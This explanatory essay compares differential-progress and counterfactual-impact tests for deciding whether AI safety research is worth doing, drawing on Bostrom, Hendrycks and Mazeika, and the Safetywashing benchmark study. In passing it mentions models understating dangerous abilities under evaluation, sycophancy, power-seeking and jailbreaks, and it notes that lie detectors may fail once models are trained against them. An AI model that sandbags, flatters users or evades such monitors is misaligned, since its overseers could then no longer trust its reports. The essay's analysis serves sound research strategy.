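# Counterfactual impact and differential progress as tests of whether AI research is worth doing

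## The two tests and where they disagree

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing harm. Much of what they learn, such as how a model works inside or how to get it to follow instructions, can also help people build stronger models. So the field repeatedly faces the problem of how to judge work that may make AI both safer and more powerful.

Differential progress and counterfactual impact are two common tests of whether AI research is worth doing. The differential progress test compares what the work adds to safety with what it adds to capabilities, meaning the general abilities of AI systems. The counterfactual impact test compares what happens if someone does the work with what would happen if they did not. A project can pass one test and fail the other.

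### Who has to decide

Researchers face the problem when they pick a project, funders when they choose what to pay for, and authors when they decide who else should see a result.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) took up the author's version in a post on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a neural network. They saw several ways such findings could lead to stronger AI. An insight might directly make a network more capable, though they knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had done so. It might also give someone else the idea for a capabilities paper. They knew of two such papers, and a core motivation for both was the AI company Anthropic's work on "induction heads", components of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. Better tools for looking inside a model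 might also let engineers try things faster. Hobbhahn and Chan advised showing work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They urged caution by default because an author can't take back a published idea.

Hobbhahn and Chan also asked other researchers for their opinions. One of them, Stephen Casper, wrote that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described a current dispute over whether to do one kind of research. Some researchers want to reserve interpretability for auditing finished models, for instance with lie detectors. They fear that if companies train models against such tools, the training won't really work and the tools will stop working too. Nanda's best guess is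 that people who object even to research on the subject think the results are likely enough to harm safety if someone uses them.

### The terms

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. An example is a training method that makes a model better at both programming and translation with the same number of chips.

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment, which is getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and tests that catch a model understating its dangerous abilities when examined. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary, covering technical work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Its agenda, which had more than 100 contributors, runs from measuring risks, through building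 and controlling systems, to preparing society for failures.

Capabilities research is defined by its effect and safety research by its purpose, so one paper can be both. A gain in general capabilities that arises as a by-product of safety research is called a capabilities externality. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. People favour answers that are harmless and useful, so the method trains for both. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite RLHF as a safety technique that also improves performance. They focus on cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China, where each side may worry about giving the other a stronger model. But they add that the prospect of advancing dual-use capabilities,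 which can serve harmful as well as good ends, could be a reason not to do some projects even alone, depending on the project and how much risk the actor will accept.

The remaining terms concern what would have happened anyway. The stock illustration is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations and seems to have saved 100 people. If this surgeon had turned the job down, though, the hospital would probably have hired somebody else, who would have operated too. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, a 2015 article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives this example and then qualifies it.

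Gross effect is everything a project produces, in this case the 100 lives. The baseline is the course of events without the work, which here means the same hospital with the next candidate in the post. Net effect is what remains after subtracting what others would have produced anyway. If the next candidate would have saved 97 of the patients, the surgeon's net effect is three lives. (When people in these debates call a project "net positive" they usually mean that its benefits outweigh its harms, which is a different subtraction.)

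Replaceability is the degree to which others would have produced the same result in time if this researcher had not. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who look for the ways to do the most good, explains the idea for jobs and then extends it to donations. A donor can ask whether somebody else would have filled the charity's funding gap. In research, replaceability depends mostly on how much later somebody else would have produced the result. A method that a second team was going to publish a month later is highly replaceable, unlike one that nobody else would have found for twenty years.

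John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, applies this to the history of science in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* (2024). Several people have often made the same discovery independently, and these cases help show which parts of scientific progress were bound to happen. Wentworth argues that a researcher who wants a large counterfactual impact should instead study discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making.

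Nobody can observe the baseline, which is what would have happened without a given action. EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning* points out that the baseline often remains substantially uncertain even after someone has acted. A researcher deciding on a project has to estimate the baseline in advance, with less information.

### The tests in plain words

The differential test is whether a project advances safety more than it advances capabilities. The simple form of the test, which is the one now in dispute, compares gross effects. It counts all the safety and all the capability the project produces, even if someone else might have produced either. The idea comes from older proposals about the order in which technologies should arrive. Hobbhahn and Chan use a form of the test when they say that publishing seems robustly good as long as it doesn't advance capabilities more than alignment.

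Someone who applies the counterfactual test judges their research by its net effect, meaning what will be different because they did it. If a result was coming anyway, they assign little credit for it when it improves safety and little blame when it advances capabilities.

Funders use both tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million commitment, funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. One of its criteria is "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" If several groups are knowingly racing to solve the same problem, the foundation may not prioritize that work, because somebody will probably solve it without the foundation's money. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the foundation tells applicants that it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, since that research can typically find other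 backers. It admits that this is often hard to evaluate.

The same foundation says it wants differential progress, but it contrasts cooperative abilities with dual-use ones rather than safety with capabilities, as is usual. An AI system that understands other agents better may be better at both cooperating with them and deceiving them. One that can bind itself to an agreement may also be able to bind itself to a threat. The foundation looks for research that advances the helpful abilities substantially more than those that also serve deception and manipulation. It treats the two tests as separate considerations.

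### Sudhir's comment

The sharpest statement of a conflict between the tests is in *Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong. Sudhir calls the AI safety community's use of differential progress to evaluate research "ill-motivated".

Sudhir writes that most capabilities advances are "not very counterfactual", because some similar advance would have come along regardless, whereas safety research is counterfactual. If that is right, a researcher who weighs the gross effects of their work on capabilities and safety against each other gives too much weight to capabilities, because most of those gains would have happened anyway.

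On this view, the differential test leaves out supply. The value of another unit of something depends on how much of it already exists or soon will, and a comparison of gross effects doesn't account for that. Sudhir makes the point in economic terms, arguing in part that the test measures absolute advantage (being able to make more of something) when it should measure comparative advantage (giving up less to make it). Correcting for supply would not fully fix the test. Sudhir adds that, even with true market values, producing safety worth more than the capability produced would not be a principled condition for going ahead.

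Sudhir fears that a community that keeps insisting on differential progress will fill up with "harmless but useless work". The first examples are research on AI bias and AI disinformation. A third, which Sudhir admits is more controversial, is safety research tied so closely to present-day systems that its lessons won't carry over to later ones. All of this can easily pass the differential test because it adds almost nothing to capabilities. But a serious solution to alignment will very likely require people to imagine more powerful architectures and learn something deeper about intelligence. Such work looks bad on a differential test because it might also advance capabilities.

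In a separate post on the same page, Sudhir describes another kind of crowding out, inside AI companies. Sudhir argues that alignment research is a "luxury good" for these companies, and so would be among the first things they cut if regulators imposed general costs on them or made them spend on problems such as privacy and misinformation. Sudhir thinks this is already happening on a large scale. A reader found the claim plausible and asked for numbers. The same rivals for money and staff appear in both complaints, but only the first complaint is an objection to the differential test.

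The comment states a position without data or a worked example. One reader who replied to Sudhir concluded from it that "counterfactual differential progress" is the right standard for deciding what to publish, which would combine the two tests instead of choosing between them. The same reader described being stuck on that decision. They had ideas about several routes from current AI to a dangerous general intelligence, each with a plan for aligning the result, but could not explain the plans without explaining the designs. The plans sounded unconvincing in public because they had to stay vague, and only a handful of people could help improve them in private.

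### A project on which the tests disagree

Suppose a researcher has an idea for monitoring what an AI system plans to do before it acts. The method makes the system write its plans into a separate part of the network, in a form people can read. Nobody else is pursuing anything like it. The researcher expects it to work on some systems and fail on others, so it would be a partial gain in safety.

As a by-product, a separate store for plans lets a system keep track of much longer tasks, which makes it far more useful as an engineer or an office worker. Three companies are already building this kind of memory by other means, and each expects to have it working within a few months.

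A funder who uses the differential test compares how much the project advances safety with how much it advances capabilities. The project produces a partial monitoring method and a large jump in the ability to carry out long tasks. The capabilities advance is bigger, so the funder turns the project down.

A funder who uses the counterfactual test first excludes whatever would have happened anyway. The companies will have their memory within months with or without the researcher, so the project is responsible only for how much sooner the jump comes. Nobody else is working toward the monitoring method, and it would not exist without the researcher, so this funder pays for the project.

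Both funders have the same facts. If the companies had instead given up on the memory last year, with no plans to return to it, the differential verdict would stay the same because the project's output would not have changed. The counterfactual verdict might well reverse, because the researcher would then be responsible for the whole jump. If the companies were still working on the memory but another laboratory was going to finish the same monitoring method by the summer, the second funder would have little left to pay for.

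The first funder could also dispute the original verdict without questioning any of the facts. A few months may be worth a great deal if safety researchers badly need the time. Or the funder may think it wrong to help bring about something dangerous, however many others stand ready to do it. The disagreement between the tests therefore turns on four questions:

1. How soon would others have made the same capabilities advance?
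2. Which safety research would others have done anyway, and which would have gone undone?
3. Is safety research shorter of time, so that even a small acceleration of AI does serious damage, or of people to do the work?
4. Does the fact that someone else would do a harmful piece of work justify doing it oneself?

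## The case for asking whether work advances safety more than capabilities

### The order in which technologies arrive

The differential test began as a proposal about whole technologies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that bans would be enough to stop inventions that might end civilisation. If a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, somebody will probably develop it, since the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

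People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom uses the term differential technological development for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The practice is much older than the term. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

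Bostrom's argument assumes that a dangerous technology is almost certain to arrive even if some people refuse to build it, so their work is replaceable in the long run. It must also assume that their refusal can delay the technology. If another team could always deliver the same result the next day, nobody could slow a technology by refusing to work on it, and the advice to hold back dangerous technologies would be pointless.

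Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2045 and a defence against it in 2050, leaving five years without protection. Bringing the defence forward by three years cuts the exposed period to two years, but bringing both forward by three years leaves it at five. Bostrom therefore treats developments that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, except in countries "we identify as responsible", which gain an edge over possible enemies. And if the dangerous technology was never going to arrive, the defence protects against nothing. The value of defensive work thus depends on what would have happened otherwise. The simple form of the differential test leaves out this part of the original reasoning because it only adds up what a project produces.

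Bostrom later put forward a stronger version of the premise, which EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes as the hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow. "Eventually" can be a very long time. People apparently flew paper lanterns before the year 200, but nobody went up in a hot-air balloon until 1783. Because the conjecture gives no dates, it is little help to a researcher deciding whether to publish this year.

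Michael Nielsen (2024) also questions the premise in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, where he finds Bostrom too dismissive of bans. A ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone, just as a house lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen thinks opposition to nuclear power plausibly stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology, despite their commercial potential, by making them so expensive to develop that nobody did. If that is right, people partly create or destroy commercial potential. Whether someone who refuses to do the work would be replaced then depends on how many others refuse, since each refusal might make it a little less likely that somebody else steps in.

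### From technologies to research results

Bostrom wrote about technologies, but researchers mostly produce ideas, and some of the ideas that safe AI might need aren't technology in the ordinary sense. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon mention problems in decision theory, the study of rational choice, and in the theory of value. They therefore proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it. A history of these terms written for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes their view that AI safety work should outpace capability work, so that people develop safe superhuman AI before they develop superhuman AI that may not be safe. Their principle still concerns the order of progress, but it applies to solving research problems rather than developing technologies.

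The Convergence Analysis post also drops the word "intellectual" so that the idea can cover changes such as the spread of democracy. It points out that an action can count as differential progress and still be a mistake. For example, slowing a technology that carries a minute risk and would greatly improve people's lives reduces risk, but it may do far more harm than good.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues made this case to governments, research funders and companies in *Differential technology development* (2022). Their model is climate policy, which has given preferential support to low-emission technologies. They look at a whole portfolio of technologies and ask which ones lower the risk from others. Defensive and safety technologies can do this, as can safer substitutes. The approach requires foreseeing a technology's effects and changing its timing, and they conclude that both are "sometimes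 viable". They present it as one way of thinking about policy, to be used alongside broader governance. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), kept the focus on relative timing under the new name.

A technology's effects are often hard to foresee. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help against other dangers, including those of nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was mainly about the danger from AI. Its version of the differential progress principle, as given in a university seminar outline, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, is to slow, in particular, technologies that raise the level of existential risk. A 2026 paper by Bostrom, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's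 *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), considers timing from the standpoint of the people it would affect. For many settings of the paper's model, the best course is to move quickly to the capability for general AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

The principle is compatible with all of these positions because it leaves open which technologies are dangerous. Nielsen collects cases on which well-informed people disagree. A missile shield looks defensive, but it could make its owner more willing to strike first. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or might let companies and governments control them. Nielsen suspects that opinions depend partly on which danger people are discussing. He recommends that a range of independent evaluators keep reassessing what counts as protective, and he worries because funders are already paying for work based on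 that label.

### The version for machine learning researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, turned the idea into a test that a researcher could apply to a single method. They start from the premise that greater intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model avoids more accidents, but it can also do more damage when someone misuses it or when it pursues the wrong goal.

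A researcher trying to raise a model's score on some safety property might improve only that property, or might make the whole model more capable, which raises the safety score too. Both results look like safety progress in a paper that reports only the safety score. But the second also creates a capabilities externality, whose effect on overall safety is unclear.

Safety and capabilities research can each advance the other. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before it learns a particular task, became popular because it makes models more accurate, but it also makes them more robust. Training on user preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is safety work that also makes models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling longer-lasting human values instead, such as knowledge and friendship.

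Truthfulness is harder to classify because a model can become more truthful by being right more often, by stating levels of confidence that match how often it is right, or by honestly reporting what it holds to be true. The first is a general capability, so researchers who want a clear gain in safety should work on the other two.

They ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, or "so to speak" a safety-capabilities ratio. They give no formula for the ratio, and one would be hard to write because scores on safety and capabilities tests have no common unit. In practice, they recommend that researchers measure how much a method improves its safety metric, then how it affects some proxy for general capabilities, such as image classification accuracy or the reward an agent earns in Atari games. Another problem is deciding how high the ratio would have to be.

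They also suggest a stricter rule for the more cautious, which is to avoid general capabilities externalities altogether. A method that adds ten points to a safety score and one point to general accuracy may well improve the balance between safety and capabilities, but it fails this rule. Their reason for the rule is that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved "by default". That brings back a baseline, which is what happens to safety when everyone carries on making models better.

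### Moving along the line and shifting it

The paper's example of a default comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. The safety property is anomaly detection, the ability to detect inputs unlike those the model learned from. A self-driving car needs something like this when it encounters an object it has no category for.

The usual metric for anomaly detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

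Hendrycks and Mazeika plot the classification accuracy of a set of models against their AUROC for anomaly detection. The points follow a rising line, so models that classify better also tend to detect anomalies better. A researcher can therefore raise AUROC by building a better classifier, but the resulting model is no safer than its accuracy would predict. A different method might raise AUROC without changing accuracy, which would put the model above the line, and only this kind of gain counts as differential progress.

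The trend line also shows that better classifiers alone wouldn't be enough. Extended to perfect accuracy, it reaches an AUROC of only about 88%, so the detector would still rank about one pair in eight the wrong way round. Doing better requires methods that raise AUROC above what the trend predicts from accuracy. The plot includes some that do so with little gain in accuracy, so this is possible, at least for this property.

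Some researchers object that they must advance capabilities to study the safety problems of more advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require this, and that advancing capabilities is "obviously not neglected", so safety researchers can leave that work to others and use the results later. Other teams argue that they should race to build powerful AI first because their motives are the purest. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it highly dubious that any team could count on keeping a large lead, and that even if one could, putting the same resources into safety might reduce the risk more.

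The first answer depends on replaceability. If the rest of the field will produce the capabilities anyway, safety researchers have little reason to produce them, but they also do less harm when they produce some by accident, which is Sudhir's point about counterfactual capabilities gains. Elsewhere in the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika tell researchers to prefer neglected problems because one more person adds less to a crowded one. They therefore discount safety work that others are already doing, but don't apply a matching discount to capabilities externalities.

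### Measuring safety benchmarks against capabilities

The ImageNet plot covers one safety property and one kind of model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, carried out what they describe as the most extensive analysis up to that time of safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capabilities as improvements in safety, and they wanted to know which benchmarks make that easy.

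They used 27 base models, which had learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which had further training in following instructions and holding a conversation. The first step was to give each model a single capabilities score. They took its results on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and put every benchmark on the same scale. Then they ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. In symbols, if *B* is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

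capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 78.3% of the variation among base models and 70.8% among chat models, so a model that does well on one of these tests tends to do well on the others.

Next they arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer, and compared each safety benchmark with the capabilities score. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. It is 100% if the models rank in the same order on safety as on capabilities, −100% if the order is exactly reversed, and near zero if the two orders are unrelated.

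To judge what counts as a high correlation, they measured how closely the capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another. The average among chat models was 67.5%, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities at about that level is no more distinct from them than one capabilities test is from another. They treated anything under 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

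| Benchmark | What a model needs for a high safety score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give good answers over several turns of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Win users' votes against another, anonymous model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
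| GCG | Resist jailbreaks that a computer search has produced | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are commonly used to measure alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench tracks capabilities more closely than the average capabilities benchmark, and Chatbot Arena tracks them only slightly less closely. Ren and colleagues conclude that a company could raise its alignment scores without making anything safer. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with capabilities.

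Results could differ widely within a single field. Scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capabilities, while scores on tests of how models behave did not, and the more capable chat models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues also wrote out the usual verbal arguments for and against working on most of the fields. These arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks were separate from capabilities, and Ren and colleagues take this as a reason to measure instead of arguing.

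Their clearest case of capabilities leaking into a safety score concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One popular measure, the Brier score, splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, E is an average over those levels, and lower scores are better. A model that always assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always assigns 95% and is right 95% of the time. The first part is therefore zero for both. The second part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the stronger one, so the stronger model gets a much better score on a calibration test purely because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with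 accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the calibration part alone.

### What the correlations can settle

A high correlation is evidence of what would happen without safety research. Scores on TruthfulQA rise with the computation used to train a model almost as reliably as scores on capabilities tests do (the correlation is 83.1%). So if a company trains a much larger model next year, its TruthfulQA score will probably go up even if nobody there researches truthfulness. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should put less effort into problems that larger models will probably solve and more into those that will remain or get worse.

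That advice about counterfactual impact comes from a study of differential progress. The study addresses one part of the counterfactual question: whether a safety property would have improved anyway as models grew. A researcher can't use it to find out how soon somebody else would have made a particular capabilities advance, or whether another safety team was about to publish the same method.

The correlation might also be partly the result of safety work, since companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most safety training. Base models provide a partial check because they haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Their TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 69.7% with capabilities, so safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

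These figures are of limited use for judging a research project, because Ren and colleagues scored benchmarks by comparing many models, whereas a project usually changes one model, or one method that many models could use. They note that the Brier score may isolate calibration well when researchers compare techniques on a single model, but that it misleads when used to compare different models. The same distinction applies to the two question-answering tests they examined under "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Scores on both tests correlate closely with capabilities, at 77.7% and 88.8%. But a researcher could hold the model fixed and use the same questions to find out whether one way of supervising it catches more errors than another, so the correlation doesn't settle whether that experiment is worth running.

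A rank correlation also ignores the size of a gain. If each more capable model were only slightly safer than the last, the correlation would be 100%, but scaling would still leave nearly all of the problem unsolved. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, and they are most concerned about benchmarks where both the correlation and the slope are high.

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is useful either, as they acknowledge. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. On the WMDP tests, which penalise hazardous knowledge, a model that knew nothing would do very well. The three main bias benchmarks also had low correlations, between −37.3% and 33.2%. Sudhir had named bias research as the sort of harmless work that would pass a differential test, and on these figures much of it would. The correlations can't show whether it is also useless,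 as Sudhir thinks.

The figures will also become outdated. The sample ranged from very small chat models to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which were strong open models in early 2024. ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool the language models of its day, may once have measured something separate from general ability, but by 2024 its correlation with capabilities was 81.5%. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis regularly as developers adopt new training methods.

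By 2026 their measure had turned up in a proposal for policy. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, imagines a regulator that arranges cooperation between AI companies, charges a fee for each deal and spends the money on alignment research. Some of that research will also speed up capabilities. Kapelko represents this with a number ρ between 0 and 1, defined as the correlation of the funded work with the main capabilities component in Ren and colleagues' analysis:

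growth in the rate of safety learning = α(1 − ρ)*rM*

added growth in capabilities = κρ*rM*

The money coming in is *rM*, where *r* is the fee per deal and *M* is the flow of deals. α and κ measure how effectively money turns into safety and capabilities, respectively. When ρ is 0, all of the money helps safety. At 0.787, the figure for MT-Bench, only about a fifth of it would. Kapelko proves that if ρ is low enough, the fund eventually ends a race in which companies deploy AI even though they should expect to lose by doing so. If ρ is too high, arranging more deals doesn't help.

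This makes differential progress a condition for the scheme to work, and it requires the correlation to mean more than Ren and colleagues established. Their correlations describe how models rank on a benchmark, not the share of a research budget that ends up advancing capabilities. Some are negative, which a share can't be. A regulator would need another way to estimate ρ for a set of grants.

### Why use the test in practice

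Even an imperfect measurement is easier to check than a guess about what other people will do. To apply the two steps that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, a researcher runs a model with and without the new method and records a safety score and a capabilities score each time. Anyone with the same model can repeat the comparison. By contrast, to estimate the counterfactual impact of the monitoring method, the funder in the earlier example had to know how close three companies were to building their own long-term memory, and companies tend to keep such plans secret.

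The measurement misses the ideas a paper can give other researchers without changing the score of any model in it, as Anthropic's work on induction heads did. For work that leads more to new ideas than to new methods, the differential test also requires judgement, and so loses some of its advantage.

The differential test is also harder to manipulate out of self-interest than the counterfactual test. Almost anyone who wants to do exciting work on capabilities can say that a rival is about to do it. The person making this estimate often gains from it, and no later observation can prove them wrong. People can abuse the differential test too, mainly by choosing what to call safety. Ren and colleagues describe companies that want to look responsible, grant applicants who present capabilities work as safety work, and papers that count as safety research because a safety team wrote them. They also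 criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on part of a bias benchmark, BBQ Disambiguated, as a measure of safety. The benchmark's designers had included that part as a plain question-answering comparison, and its correlation with capabilities was 76.8%. But outsiders could compute that correlation and object.

A shared rule matters more as a field grows, because each team measures its impact against a baseline that includes what all the other teams do. Suppose ten safety teams have each discovered the same trick for training models faster. Each team reasons that the other nine will publish it, so its own paper will make no difference, and all ten publish. If they had all followed a rule against capabilities externalities, AI companies would not have had the trick until somebody outside the field found it. How much the rule achieves depends on how long that would have taken, but the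 ten separate estimates of "no difference" clearly leave out the delay the teams could have caused together.

Rules of this kind are hard to keep. Ren and colleagues give the example of research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures, where early papers proposed metrics that controlled for general ability and later work drifted back to metrics that didn't. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark, and they want the designers of every new safety evaluation to report its correlation with capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika supply a form, the "x-risk sheet", for authors to analyse how their paper bears on existential risk. Reporting is less demanding than the strict rule. Researchers could agree to publish the size of a capabilities gain even if they disagree about how much to blame someone for a gain that was coming anyway.

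## The case for asking what would have happened otherwise

### Making a difference

People who subtract the gains that would have happened anyway think the value of an act is the difference it makes. Much of the writing on this idea is about careers. *Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours article, argues that if "making a difference" means anything, it must mean causing good that would not otherwise have happened.

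The philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity and save ten lives a week. A slightly less able replacement would save nine, so by taking the job Sophie would save one extra life a week. She could instead take a highly paid job and donate most of her salary. Someone else would otherwise have taken that job too, but would probably have donated little, so nearly all of her donations would be money that charities wouldn't have received without her. MacAskill thinks every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference, so this reasoning should not interest only consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results.

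The best argument for using a baseline is that without one, people can mistake harm for good. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside at an accident and revives the injured person, but damages their spine for life. The bystander saved a life, but the person would have recovered fully in the paramedics' care, so the bystander's intervention only did harm.

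If people give a roughly constant share of national income to charity, a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 has mostly taken it from other charities, and does good only if their charity spends it better than the others would have. 80,000 Hours adds that starting a project can set a field back if it keeps someone else from starting a better version. An AI safety team could set back its field this way even if its project does nothing to advance AI capabilities.

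### Discoveries as time shifts

If one researcher doesn't make a discovery, somebody else usually will, so the discovery mostly changes when people know something. Most research results can be delayed without the harm that a ten-year wait for the next surgeon would do to a patient who needs an operation today.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is only the value of having the information sooner. He uses this to explain a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could do something important and didn't. The mathematician Haggstrom (2014) quotes and defends the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*. A slightly earlier result can be extremely valuable if people use it at once, either in practice or as the basis for other research, but in the second case that further research must itself be important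 and urgent.

The forum post *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* gives the example of oxygen. Scheele discovered it in 1772 and Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. The discovery had a huge influence on chemistry, but Scheele seems to have brought it forward by two years at most.

Research can matter a great deal even if it only brings a result forward by a short time. Carl Shulman, writing for the 80,000 Hours blog, used the 781,000 deaths from malaria in 2009 to calculate that ending the disease one day sooner would save 2,139 lives, and 40 seconds sooner would save one. Shulman thinks others would eventually have made the discoveries of Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder behind much of the Green Revolution in farming, but Borlaug probably saved millions of lives by making them years earlier. Shulman also describes a panel that considered raising annual spending on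 HIV vaccine research from $900 million to $1 billion. The panel found that the benefits would greatly exceed the cost if the increase brought forward by about five months a vaccine otherwise expected in 20 to 30 years.

The same reasoning applies when the result is dangerous. A critic told Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, that this work must have been neutral at best if other people would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that it matters whether things are done sooner and in a different way. By the critic's logic, scaling up language models would also be neutral, because companies had other reasons to do it. In his view, the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

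This reply also limits Sudhir's objection to the differential test. Even if most capabilities advances are "not very counterfactual", a safety researcher who makes one has still brought it forward by some amount of time, and can't assume that amount is zero without estimating it.

Sometimes, though, the estimate really is zero, with odd results. Haggstrom describes two groups of mathematicians who announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that they worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing, and that the proof would have taken another ten years without either group. Then neither paper made any difference, because the other existed, yet together they brought the proof forward by a decade. Haggstrom points out that a hot dog and a bun may also be worth more together than apart, but the two papers differ from them because each contained the whole proof.

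The ten safety teams that all publish the same trick are in this position. Zero is the correct estimate of counterfactual impact for one team that can't influence the rest, but not for a funder who supports all ten. Methods such as Shapley values divide credit within a group, but they don't measure what one team's decision changes.

### Calculating the shift

To turn a capabilities gain into time, suppose a single number *C* measures capability and grows in proportion to its own size:

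d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

Here *t* is time and *k* is the growth rate. This is exponential growth, like money earning compound interest. Now somebody makes a discovery that raises capability at once from *C* to *C* + *d*. The field would have reached *C* + *d* by itself after growing by a factor of 1 + *d*/*C*, which takes

time shift = ln(1 + *d*/*C*) / *k*

where ln is the natural logarithm. After the jump, the field is exactly where it would have been that much later, and it continues from there along the same curve. So every later level of capability arrives earlier by the same amount.

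If capability doubles every year, *k* is ln 2, or about 0.693 per year. For a 1% jump, the shift is 0.00995 divided by 0.693, or 0.0144 years. That is about five days, whether the dangerous level is two years away or twenty.

The argument doesn't depend on exponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, allows growth to follow any rule *f*(*C*) that depends only on the current level. Each small gain in capability takes a time equal to its size divided by the rate of growth. Adding these up gives the time from *C* to a later level *L*:

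time to reach *L* = ∫ d*C*/*f*(*C*), from *C* to *L*

A jump to *C* + *d* removes the first piece of this sum and leaves the rest alone. The time saved is therefore

time shift = ∫ d*C*/*f*(*C*), from *C* to *C* + *d*

which is how long the field would have needed to make the same step. The later level *L* has dropped out. For any growth law of this kind, someone who wants to know how much a discovery accelerated AI has only to ask how long everyone else would have taken to get equally far.

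### The dispute over compounding

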